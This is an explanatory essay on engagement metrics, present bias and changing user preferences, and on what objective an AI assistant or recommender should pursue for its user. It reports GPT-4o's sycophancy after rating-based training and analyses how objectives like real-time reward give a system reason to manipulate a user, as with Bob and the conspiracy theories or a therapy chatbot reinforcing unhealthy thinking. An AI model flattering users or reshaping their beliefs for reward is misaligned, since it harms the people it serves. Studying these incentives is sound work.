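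The platform can't tell from the length of a visit which kind of change it has made. If she watches nine videos on average, p may have risen to 0.8, which makes the visit worth 6. Or p may be 0 and q may have risen to 0.89 because she finds more that she wants to watch, which makes the visit worth 18.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that only the values of the woman's deliberate self are her own. The platform could not learn this from her visits.

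### When engagement is a sound guide

In this model, the most engaging content can be worse for the user than other available content for only two reasons. It may be harder to stop watching. Or it may hold her interest for longer but give her less per item, like a series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If the available content varies little in either respect, a platform can safely maximise engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if p is never above a, and the value per item is always within ε of some v₀, then

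$$\text{value lost}\;\le\;2\varepsilon T^*+\frac{a(v_0+\varepsilon)}{1-a}$$

where T* is the average length of a visit with the content that is best for her. With a = 0.1, ε = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and T* = 5, she loses at most 1.3 of the roughly 10 she could have had.

Content that appeals to the impulsive self isn't always bad for her. If v rises with p, as in v = 3 + p, her visits are worth most at p = 0.55, at 11.5 compared with 10 at p = 0. Engagement and value rise together up to that point. Beyond it, value falls while engagement keeps rising to its peak at p = 0.94, where her visits are worth nothing.

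A platform can check which situation it is in by surveying people after their visits. In the example with p = 0.9, a visit of one video is worth 2 to her on average, a visit of nine about 3.7, and a visit of thirty about −5.7. Value that rises and then falls as visits get longer indicates good content that people find hard to leave. The platform can also count how many people open the app, since longer visits by fewer people are a bad sign. Surveys produce far less data than logs, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to decide how far to trust engagement rather than to replace it.

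### How much of their use people would rather avoid

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured self-control and habit on people's own phones. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants, chosen at random, got $2.50 for every hour by which they cut this use over three weeks. A separate random draw gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and in most cases people could not override a limit on the spot.

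The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 for three more weeks of the tool. Someone whose use matched her plans would have no reason to set such limits or give up money for the tool.

The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day while they lasted. Over the three weeks after they ended, the same people used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and over the next three weeks, 12 minutes less. An engineer who fitted a model with fixed tastes to data from those later weeks would conclude that these people liked social media less than the control group did, when the only difference was that they had recently used less of it.

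People knew about the habit and predicted the lasting effect of the payments quite accurately, but they hardly acted on this knowledge. Those who learned three weeks in advance that the payments were coming had a reason to start weakening the habit early, yet they cut their use by only about 12% as much as full attention to the habit would imply. Allcott and colleagues interpret this as a form of projection bias. The control group also underestimated its future use by about 4%, which suggests slight naivety.

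To estimate how much use comes from poor self-control, Allcott and colleagues assume that the limits eliminated the problem while people had them. On that assumption, poor self-control directly adds 22 minutes of use a day. Because using less today also weakens demand tomorrow, their model puts the long-run total at 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. This figure depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how fast habits fade, though most of the alternatives they tried gave larger effects.

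*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary for policymakers, shows how much people differ. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%, so a platform that discounted everyone's use by 31% would misjudge many of them. That figure may also not hold for other users today, because the participants were volunteers whom the surveys had guided through setting limits, and short videos have become much more common since 2020. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks and think that people still get substantial value from the time they spend on the apps, so overuse does not mean that people would be better off without them.

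### What people say they want to see

Time limits show that people want less, but not which posts they would drop. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 American Twitter users about individual tweets (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). Twitter's ranking at about that time predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or staying on it for two minutes. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, and the ten latest from accounts they followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

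Overall, users liked the ranked tweets slightly better than the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. The ranked tweets were angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking on. A static model can't explain why people spent longer on a feed whose political tweets they liked less, unless it treats either their answers or their use of the site as mistaken.

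Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the ten tweets each person rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets removed most of this problem. They chose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement ranking had selected, so a platform with millions of tweets might get a better result from the same ratings.

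Chatbot developers have had similar trouble with ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* says that one of several changes was to add a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that the changes together had weakened its main training reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). It had tested models on small groups of users before release, but it judged those tests by ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage, which are also immediate reactions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* admits that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and says that it will weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Users may put no more thought into a rating than into a click, and they are poorly placed to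 judge a flattering reply they have just read.

### Asking the same question again

People also change their answers when they have time to consider them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependants, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the organ. Each session had 60 pairs. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the position of the patients shuffled so that people would not recognise the repeats. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks.

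On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were evenly divided. People who took more facts into account were also less consistent. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise, but this evidence doesn't establish that, because under the Boltzmann rule someone with fixed values also picks the less valued option more often when the two are close in value.

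They found better evidence of change by fitting a separate model to each person's answers in each session and checking how often the models agreed. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew. The correlation was weak, at −0.12, but random slips alone would not produce it. The participants seemed to change in different ways:

- About half gave fairly steady answers to the repeated pairs, and these people tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired.
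- A group of 55 gave unsteady answers although the fitted models stayed much the same, which looks like noise around a fixed view.
- For 153 people, both the answers and the fitted weights moved a lot.

It is hard to tell how far the views of those 153 people really shifted. Keswani and colleagues added up the changes in each person's fitted weights from one session to the next, so the total can only grow, and it would grow even for someone who answered at random. They also split people at the median, so the group sizes are little evidence of how common instability is.

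When models were each trained on one person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. For a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. Noise alone would cause a gap like this, because random answers can't be predicted. But for the unsteadiest group, errors also rose with the number of questions since training in three of the four sessions used for training. That suggests their preferences really changed, although tiredness may contribute. A model trained on the fourth session could be tested on later questions only from the fifth, so any rise there happened within a single sitting.

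The participants were laypeople deciding imaginary cases over a few days. Doctors who make such decisions might be more consistent, and anyone's views might change more over a year.

### Telling change from noise

If each question comes up only once, a surprising answer could be a slip or the start of a new view, and there is no second answer to compare it with. Repeating questions both within a session and across sessions makes it possible to separate the two. Suppose a man gives the wrong answer by his own lights 10% of the time. Two answers to the same question in one session will differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. If his views stay fixed, answers two weeks apart will also differ 18% of the time. If he has reversed his view on a fifth of the questions by then, they will differ

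$$0.8\times 0.18+0.2\times 0.82=31\%$$

of the time. Working backwards, the share of views that reversed is

$$c=\frac{D_{\text{across}}-D_{\text{within}}}{1-2D_{\text{within}}}=\frac{0.308-0.18}{0.64}=0.2$$

where D is the share of repeated answers that differ. This assumes that he slips equally often in both sessions. The kidney study repeated questions in the way this calculation needs, but its range of 6% to 20% pools repeats within and between sessions.

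A third session would help show whether a change lasts. If he was in an odd mood in the second session, his answers in the third should return to those of the first. Even a lasting change could come from reflection or from boredom with the task. Keswani and colleagues think researchers will have to ask people for their reasons, because choices alone don't reveal them.

Designers need to distinguish noise in a user's answers from changes in her views. They should average as many answers as possible to reduce noise, but if her views have changed, the average will include answers she no longer agrees with.

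### Giving old answers less weight

The simplest remedy for change is to record when people gave each answer and to count recent answers more. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this for a standard way of training language models, in which people choose between pairs of replies and the model learns to favour the ones they chose. They weight an answer that is k periods older than the newest one by γ^k. (Here γ discounts the past and has nothing to do with how anyone values the future.)

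Suppose a woman ordered fries every Monday for thirty weeks and then salad for ten. An assistant that weights all her orders equally would estimate that she picks salad 25% of the time. If it discounts older orders by a factor of γ = 0.8 per week, it would estimate 89%. But if her taste never changed and she has a 25% chance of picking salad each week, discounting makes the estimate worse. The discounted estimate rests on the equivalent of nine orders instead of forty, so it will typically be off by about 14 percentage points instead of 7.

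Son and colleagues found that their method clearly outperformed ordinary training when preferences drifted and matched it when preferences stayed the same. They created the drift themselves, for instance by switching partway from one automatic judge of replies to another, so the later labels were correct by design. A real person's latest answer may reflect a passing mood. Weighting by date also commits the designer to serving the most recent preference, and Son and colleagues point out that a model trained this way still falls behind once it is in use.

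### Ratings and return visits as evidence of lasting value

Dates don't help when the problem is temptation, because a person may be tempted every day. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) give each item an enrichment (its real value to the user) and a temptation (its immediate pull). They assume that choices and ratings both depend on a weighted average of the two, with more weight on enrichment in ratings. A platform with data on both choices and ratings can then estimate enrichment and temptation separately.

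Recommending whatever is most enriching doesn't work either, because the user can go elsewhere. Suppose a man gives enrichment a weight of 0.4 when he chooses and 0.8 when he rates:

| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 | 1 | 4.6 | 8.2 |
| Comedy | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Gossip clip | 1 | 10 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Scrolling on another site | 2 | 7 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

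A platform that relies on his choices recommends the clip, and he gets 1. If it relies on his ratings, it recommends the documentary, he leaves to scroll elsewhere, and he gets 2. The best recommendation is the comedy without the clip next to it, since he will then watch the comedy and get 6. If he would otherwise be studying for an exam, the platform may serve him best by recommending nothing.

Anwar and colleagues report that their method beat recommenders that used choices alone or enrichment alone, both in simulations and on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Those tests can't show that real viewers were better off. The method also assumes that people are more thoughtful when they rate than when they choose, which is plausible for a film they have finished but less so for a chatbot reply they have just read.

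Return visits are another kind of evidence, and they don't require a survey. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the impulsive self keeps the woman watching but the deliberate self decides whether to open the app, so how often she comes back is a better indicator of value than how long she stays. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) similarly assumes that people visit more often when they get more from what they see, and that their interest declines during long use, so a platform might do better in the long run by suggesting a pause. Other researchers have built recommenders that use the chance of a return visit to estimate lasting satisfaction.

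Habit weakens this evidence. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people still used the apps less after the payments ended, although the apps were no worse. Likewise, if a platform draws someone in this month, she will probably use it more next month even if she values it no more than before.

### Assistants that keep a record of the user

Personalised assistants store what users tell them and use it in later conversations. When a user who has said she is vegetarian asks for a steak recipe, the assistant can update its record, keep it, or treat the request as an exception, perhaps because she is cooking for a guest. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes the problem in roughly these terms and argues that better memory alone won't solve it.

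*AlpsBench* (2026) tested current models on records of real conversations and found that they had difficulty with preferences that changed and with information that users only implied. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that even capable models followed preferences less well as the conversation history grew and users expressed themselves more indirectly.

Researchers have begun to test assistants on simulated users whose preference changes they script in advance. This lets them check the assistant against a known correct answer, which the kidney study lacked. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), the script sets the old and new preference, the session after which the change takes effect, and how openly the user signals it. The topic comes up in at least three later sessions so the assistant can act on the change. About 10% of the simulated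 users never change. Without them, an assistant that revised its record at every hint could score well.

*CAPTURE* (2026) uses 480 simulated users. Some switch preferences abruptly, some shift over three to five pieces of evidence, and some go back and forth between two earlier preferences. Others have two preferences that both stay valid in different areas of life, such as brief answers at work and long ones about a hobby. An assistant that mistakes this for a change will delete a preference the user still has. The benchmark counts only what the user wrote as evidence of what she wants, which keeps an assistant from storing its own suggestion and later treating it as her preference. The study also followed 40 real people for two to three weeks, which is long enough to catch moods and changes of plan but probably not slower changes in taste.

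An assistant can also ask the user questions, which a feed rarely does. If a user who always orders salad wants fries, the assistant can ask whether to change next week's order as well. The answer will depend partly on when it asks, since the office workers in Amsterdam chose differently for the following week when they were hungry.

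## Which self an assistant should serve when the user is present-biased

Suppose an assistant knows exactly what its user values and how she discounts delay. It still has to decide what to maximise for her, because her ranking a week ahead and her ranking on the day can favour different actions. Economists face the same problem when they ask whether a cigarette tax makes smokers better off. Their answers suggest four objectives for the assistant:

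- Restarted discounting: it applies her discount function afresh at every step, as she does.
- First-day discounting: it keeps using the weights she had at the start.
- Present bias removed: it adds up her rewards without the extra weight on the present.
- Unanimity: it prefers one course to another only if at least one of her successive selves agrees and none objects.

### Four assistants at the gym

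In Skalse and Abate's gym example (a fee of 1, an effort of 16, a later benefit of 30 and weights of 1/(1+t)), the four assistants would give the advice below. The number in brackets is the value of exercising, compared with 0 for going home.

| Objective | At the start | At the gym door | At the start, if the benefit is only 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted discounting | join (1) | go home (−1) | stay away (−2.3) |
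| First-day discounting | join (1) | exercise (2) | stay away (−2.3) |
| Present bias removed | join (13) | exercise (14) | join (3) |
| Unanimity | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict |

Requiring unanimity doesn't settle whether she should join and exercise, because her selves disagree. If each self counts only what is still ahead of her, joining and exercising is worth 1 at the start, −1 at the door and 30 when she feels the benefit. The self at the door would object to the plan, and the other two would object to staying away. An assistant that requires unanimity can only advise her against joining and then going home, which costs her the fee and does nothing for any later self. If the assistant plans naively, restarted discounting leads to her joining and then going home.

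First-day discounting and removing present bias give the same answer in the original example, but different answers if the benefit is 20. Joining is then worth −1 − 16/2 + 20/3 ≈ −2.3 with her starting weights and −1 − 16 + 20 = 3 without discounting.

If an assistant discounts from the first day, its choice also depends on which day that is. Five steps before the start, she would have valued the same plan at −1/6 − 16/7 + 20/8, or about 0.05. An assistant installed then would sign her up, but one installed on the day the plan starts would keep her at home. It is hard to see why the installation date should decide whether she exercises.

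How much the assistants disagree depends on the shape of her discount curve. With quasi-hyperbolic weights of β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the plan discounted from the first day would be worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, and both assistants would tell her to join. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, think the quasi-hyperbolic formula describes people better than a hyperbola does, but they admit there is little direct evidence comparing the two.

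### The argument for removing present bias

O'Donoghue and Rabin recommend judging a person's welfare by her "long-run utility", which means setting β to 1 and keeping δ. Their case comes to something like this:

1. Her rankings conflict, so no objective can follow all of them.
2. The extra weight she puts on the present is an error and not part of what she values.
3. Her ranking from a distance is free of that error.
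4. So the value of a plan to her is the value she would give it from a distance.
5. An assistant should maximise that value.

Nobody disputes the first premise when it is applied to someone who reverses her plans. The last premise is a claim about authority, which I will test using Alice's case. Most of the disagreement is about premises 2 and 3.

An example from O'Donoghue and Rabin shows the appeal of serving the user's long-run preferences. On 1 February, virtually everyone would choose seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April over eight hours on 15 April. When 1 April arrives, most people would put the work off until the 15th. The delay adds an hour of work, and only the self who would otherwise have to start that day favours it.

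Such impatience also cannot be part of a general disregard for the future. An exponential discounter who cares just 1% more about today than about tomorrow would give a year from now a weight of 0.99^365, or about 0.03. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that nobody cares forty times as much about now as about next year. This is a good reason to model the extra weight on the present separately from ordinary patience, but it doesn't show that the extra weight is a mistake.

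*Studying Optimal Paternalism* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) simply treats the preference for immediate gratification as an error when it assesses taxes on unhealthy goods. By 2015 O'Donoghue and Rabin were more cautious. They say that economists have no agreed criterion and ask them to state their assumptions and check whether other criteria would change the conclusion. They also say that long-run utility and unanimity often agree, as they do in the film coupon example, where all the woman's selves would rather she waited for the best film than used the coupon in the first week. In the gym example the selves disagree, so unanimity doesn't rank the options.

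Removing β also leaves the designer with δ to estimate. If the benefit is 20, joining is worthwhile only if δ is above about 0.86. (The table uses δ = 1 because, seen from far enough away, a hyperbola gives neighbouring steps almost equal weight.)

### What her choices can and cannot settle

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge a person's welfare without calling any of her choices an error. Under their criterion, one option is better for her than another if she never chooses the other when both are available. They prove that any criterion that ranks two options that theirs leaves unranked must overrule some choice she makes.

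Bernheim and Rangel argue against removing the conflict by treating "going home, as she chooses at the door" and "going home, as she chooses in advance" as different outcomes, because her choices would then be useless to anyone deciding for her. When an assistant decides, she gets neither of these outcomes but a third, "going home, as the assistant chooses." To learn from her choices, the assistant has to describe the outcomes without mentioning who chose them or when, and then her choices conflict again.

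The choice-based criterion can be very cautious. Suppose a woman with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 can have 10 today or a larger reward in two days. She should wait for anything above 10 if present bias is removed, and for anything above 20 by her weights today. Under the choice-based criterion, she should wait only if the reward is above 40.

Suppose the larger reward is 30 and she could also take 16 tomorrow. She foresees that tomorrow she would take the 16, because the 30 would then be worth only 15 to her. Today that 16 is worth 8 to her, so she takes the 10. Because the 30 was available, the criterion counts this as a choice of 10 over 30.

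Bernheim and Rangel therefore discuss which choices one might leave out. One proposal is to keep only the decisions she makes all at once, by committing to a complete plan. Only her first self can choose between joining the gym and staying away, so the criterion follows that self's ranking, and she should join if the benefit is 30 and stay away if it is 20. Once she has joined, the criterion again gives no answer, because she would commit to exercising if she chose in advance but to going home if she chose at the door.

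They prove that, for ordinary saving and spending decisions, this version always selects the plan the first self likes best. They take this as support for long-run utility in some settings, provided the first period is short. But the first self's plan is selected largely because evidence about the later selves is missing. Nobody can offer a person a choice about her past, so her choices can't reveal how her later selves would rank plans that differ in their early stages.

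Other arguments for the view from a distance have clearer weaknesses. A designer could ask the woman which of her choices should count. Bernheim and Rangel object that she would have to answer before the moment arrived, so her answer would be one more view from a distance. A designer could also count her selves, since all her earlier selves agree and only the self on the day dissents. But if the designer counts the decisions she faces instead, most of them might be about something immediate, so the count could favor the self on the day. Someone might also argue that people properly appreciate a need only when they feel it, and are too intellectual about it in advance.

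Evidence other than a person's choices could sometimes show that a choice was a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel would disregard a choice if the person misunderstood her options or predicted their consequences wrongly. Their example is an American in Britain who steps into the road after looking only to the left. By this standard, a woman who knows how much effort exercise takes and how it benefits her makes no mistake when she goes home instead of exercising. If she is naive, her mistake was buying the membership, because she expected to use it. An assistant could help her avoid that mistake without favoring either of her selves, by telling her how often she has kept similar plans.

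Premise 2 is therefore a value judgement that her choices cannot confirm. It may still be reasonable, especially for a user who says she regards her impatience as a weakness.

### Who bears the cost of the plan

The woman who joins the gym is planning 16 units of effort that she doesn't have to make yet. Critics of premise 3 think a planner can easily be strict about later effort, much as people can about someone else's. Rasmusen (2012) describes how Gruber and Köszegi's model of smoking treats the costs that one dated self imposes on another, which economists call "internalities" by analogy with externalities such as pollution. Gruber and Köszegi judge welfare by the first self's utility, which settles every such conflict in the planner's favour.

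In the gym example, each self has a reason to complain about another. If the self at the door goes home, she saves 16 but a later self loses 30. The planner can prevent that loss by committing her to exercise, but then the self at the door has to bear the 16.

This objection is stronger against first-day discounting than against removing present bias. First-day discounting counts the effort at half its size because it is one step away. An assistant that removes present bias counts it at the full 16, as the woman does at the door, and still finds the plan better by 14 once she has paid the fee.

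The assistant still needs the correct rating of how unpleasant exercise is, which is 16. If it asks the user while she is on the sofa, she may say 8, and it would then approve some sessions that aren't worth the effort. It would do better to ask her during the session or just after it.

Someone who takes the selves to be separate people could still say that a total gain of 14 does not justify imposing a loss of 16 on one of them for another's sake. Most people don't think about their own lives this way. They accept an unpleasant hour at the dentist for later comfort without feeling that one self has exploited another.

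### When the discount curve reflects risk

Removing a discount is a mistake if the discount reflects real doubt about whether the reward will arrive. Suppose the woman may be transferred to another city, and the weights 1/2 and 1/3 are her chances of still being in town for the exercise and for the benefit. If the benefit is 20, joining is worth −2.3 on average, and an assistant that values it at +3 has ignored the transfer. Her choice at the door helps distinguish risk from present bias, because someone who discounts only for risk keeps her plan, as in Sozou's example. If she is still in town by then, her chance of staying for the benefit has risen to (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3. With the original benefit of 30, exercise is then worth −16 + 20 = 4, and she should go through with it. If she goes home, the risk of a transfer doesn't explain her choice. An assistant should therefore include such risks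 in its forecast and remove only the discounting that they don't explain.

### Philosophers on weighing one's selves

Philosophers have asked more broadly whether what a person wanted earlier, or will want later, gives her a reason to act now. On a traditional view of prudence, she should care equally about every part of her life. On this view, a bias towards the near is irrational, and an assistant should remove it.

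Derek Parfit challenged this view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines a patient who wakes in hospital and cannot remember whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Most people in his place would hope they had already had the ten hours. If timing in itself never matters, that hope is as irrational as a bias towards the near. Parfit also describes someone who for years wanted above all to be a poet and no longer does. If all times count equally, the old ambition gives him a reason to write poems now, which few people believe. A defender of prudence can reply that nobody can change the past, so a rule for making choices needs to be neutral only about the future.

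The point about past desires does not seem to count against first-day discounting, even though first-day discounting follows the weights of a past self. The woman at the gym door still wants the benefits of exercise, unlike the former poet, who has lost his ambition. If the assistant asked her about next week's session, she would again rank exercise first.

Parfit also thought it might be reasonable to care less about a distant future self who is connected to the present one by few memories, intentions and character traits. One objection is that this later self will suffer just as much from a neglected illness. In any case, the idea gives little support to present bias, because a person's connections to her future self may weaken over decades but hardly weaken between today and tomorrow, when present bias has its largest effect.

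Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). A person choosing between actions should score each action a by a weighted sum of the values that her past, present and future selves give it:

$$V(a)=\sum_k w_k\,U_k(a)$$

He is mainly concerned with people whose values change, but the same weighted sum can be applied to the gym example. At the gym door, exercise is worth 2 by her starting weights and −1 by her present ones. If only these two selves count, she should exercise unless the present self gets more than two-thirds of the total weight. The self who enjoys the benefit values exercise at 30, so if that self gets even a tenth of the total weight, she should exercise however the rest is divided between the other two.

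The main difficulty is how to set the weights and the scale. As with Diana's two moods, the woman's choices can't determine the scale. With equal weights, she would go home if the assistant multiplied the present self's values by three. Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom in choosing the weights. If the self at the door chooses them, she can give herself 70% of the weight and go home.

Other philosophers hold that only a person's present aims give her reasons. On the simplest version, an assistant should help a person at the gym door go home, because that is what she now most wants. Thomas Nagel objects in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that someone who will need to speak Italian in Rome in six weeks has a reason to start learning it now, even if she has no present wish to. A defender can reply that most people's present aims already include meeting their future needs, and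 that a person whose aims really didn't include this would have no reason to start learning now.

At the gym, her present aims include the later benefit, at half its value, and may also include being someone who keeps her resolutions. The assistant could not tell from her choice to go home whether she had considered this, so it would have to ask her.

### Alice's two instructions

Alice told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then asked it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Carroll and colleagues present this as a conflict between her original preference and the autonomy of "current Alice". In their terms, an assistant that corrects for her bias treats one reward function as the correct one, and its designer has to defend that choice on moral grounds.

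They also imagine that the assistant learned in training to maximise Alice's later satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her, and Alice ends up eating badly but content. Alice as she was before might have been horrified by this. Her contentment afterwards is therefore weak evidence that the assistant was right to order the food.

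The assistant first has to work out what Alice meant by asking it to refuse. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that what looks like a commitment may only reflect a wrong forecast. Someone who keeps buying snacks in small packets may be guarding against overeating, or she may expect each time that she won't want many. Similarly, Alice may have foreseen a struggle, or she may have thought that she would never want fast food again and so would give up nothing by telling the assistant to refuse. When she gives the instruction, the assistant could ask what it should do if she pleads with it later. She would still be answering before she was tempted, but her answer would show whether she had considered that situation.

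When she asks for fast food, the assistant can refuse, make her wait, remind her of her earlier instruction, or order the food. These responses rest on different assumptions about her.

Refusing assumes that Alice had the authority to bind her later self and that she foresaw circumstances like these. Like keeping to the old salad order, it protects her from a craving but serves her badly if her reasons have changed. The case for refusing is stronger if the assistant can check for such changes. In practice Alice can usually open another app, so a refusal is more like a small penalty than a binding restriction.

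An assistant that makes the user wait assumes that her craving will fade sooner than her considered wish. The delay also turns an immediate choice into a distant one. The present-biased woman who wanted fries for now but salad for the following week would keep the salad if any change applied only from the next meal. The phone limits that Allcott and colleagues tested worked this way. A short wait may not help a hungry user, because she will be hungrier when it ends.

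A reminder can help someone who has forgotten her reasons or isn't thinking about them, but it is unlikely to help someone who is well informed and simply present-biased. The woman at the gym door already knows that exercise will bring her a benefit of 30, and she still values exercising at −1.

If the assistant orders the food, it assumes that her latest request has the most authority, or that she probably has a good reason it can't see. She may be feeding a friend, or she may have reconsidered how much of her life she wants to spend dieting.

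A rough calculation shows how the choice depends on the assistant's confidence. Suppose it cannot tell whether Alice is giving in to temptation or has changed her mind for good reasons, and its mistakes cost her the following:

| Response | Loss if she is tempted | Loss if she has good reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Order the food | 10 | 0 |
| Remind her, then order if she insists | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait an hour, then order if she insists | 5 | 2 |
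| Refuse | 0 | 20 |

Let p be the probability that she is tempted. The expected loss is 10p from ordering at once, 0.5 + 7p from a reminder, 2 + 3p from a delay and 20(1 − p) from refusing. The assistant should order at once if p is below about 17%, remind her between 17% and 38%, make her wait between 38% and 78%, and refuse only above that. Different losses would move these boundaries, but a reminder or a delay is often safer when the assistant is unsure, because either does her little harm if the assistant has misjudged her.

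The calculation assumes a position on premise 2, because it counts giving in to temptation as a loss. Someone who thinks only present aims matter would set that loss to zero, and the assistant would then always order the food. Alice's first instruction is some evidence that she doesn't hold this view.

To help estimate p, the assistant could also ask her whether she wants to drop the rule altogether or only for tonight. If she wants it back tomorrow, temptation is a likely explanation, although she would give the same answer if she were going to a birthday dinner. If she wants to drop it for good, and says so again the next day after a meal, the assistant has little reason to keep refusing.

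## Objectives for an AI system whose user's tastes change

Alice's assistant had to work out whether she had changed her mind. An assistant that deals with someone every day can also change that person's mind, and its objective determines whether it gains by doing so. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI system that can influence its user and find a fault in each.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

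Bob is the man whose recommender system can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Showing him the theories makes him a believer by the next step, and leaving him alone makes him his old self again. His scores for the two actions are the same as Diana's for her trainer:

| | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he starts out | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

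By his original scores, the best policy is never to show him the theories. By the believer's scores, it is always to show them. The problem is therefore normatively ambiguous, as Diana's is. In symbols, no policy π satisfies

$$\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb E_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_\theta(t)\Big]\qquad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

Here H is the number of steps, Θ is the set of cognitive states Bob could reach, and R_θ(t) is the score that Bob in state θ gives to what happens at step t.

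A designer might add up Bob's reactions as they occur. Under this objective, leaving him alone earns 10 per step. Showing him conspiracy theories loses 100 at the first step and earns 100 at every later one.

| Steps | Always leave him alone | Always show the theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With three or more steps, the system does best by making Bob a believer. A stronger initial objection only raises the number of steps needed. If he scored his first exposure at −10,000, influencing him would be the best policy from 113 steps onward, and a feed he checked ten times a day would reach that in under two weeks. Bob's original self could prevent this by making his objection grow with the number of steps, but the believer could then raise his scores too, and Carroll and colleagues note that this contest would never end.

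Raising the discount factor γ has the same effect as adding steps. If the interaction never ends, influencing Bob is worthwhile for the system whenever γ is above 0.55, which is an effective horizon of just over two steps. An engineer who sets γ = 0.99 to make learning work better therefore also makes it worthwhile for the system to influence Bob.

### Eight objectives

The eight objectives differ in whose scores they use and in which policies they allow. In the formulas, θ_t is the user's cognitive state at step t, π₀ is a policy of doing nothing, and ξ^θ is the whole sequence of the user's cognitive states. Under each objective, the system maximises the expected value of the sum.

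| Objective | Formula |
|---|---|
| Real-time | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ |
| Final | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$ |
| Initial | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ |
| Privileged | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$, for one chosen state θ* |
| Natural-shift | $\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_0)\,R_\theta(t)$ |
| Constrained real-time | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$, subject to $P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)=P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_0)$ |
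| Myopic | $R_{\theta_t}(t)$, separately at each step |
| Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable | a policy that no θ ranks below π₀, and that no other such policy improves on |

The real-time objective makes Bob a believer, which someone might defend because he ends up happier. In another example, the same objective overrules a wish that the user never gives up. The user originally scores being left alone at 5 and interference at 0. Interference moves her into a state where she scores them at 25 and 20, so she prefers to be left alone in both states. Over two steps, leaving her alone earns 5 + 5 = 10, while interfering once and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 25 = 25. The system therefore interferes to get her into the state with the higher scores.

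As with Diana's moods, the two sets of scores may not share a common scale. Even if they do, Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect a preference she holds in both states.

The final objective scores everything by the user's judgement at the end, on the theory that people understand their lives better in hindsight. It gives the system even more reason to influence Bob. With a single step, Bob afterwards gives a score of 10 if the system leaves him alone and 100 if it shows him a conspiracy theory. The objective ignores the objections he had beforehand.

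The initial objective uses only the scores the user had at the start. If Bob starts out not believing in conspiracy theories, the system leaves him alone. If he starts out as a believer, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and would restore his belief if he lost it. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every month might not help, since he would ask for more of the same if he still believed. In their other example, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages them.

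### The would-be poet

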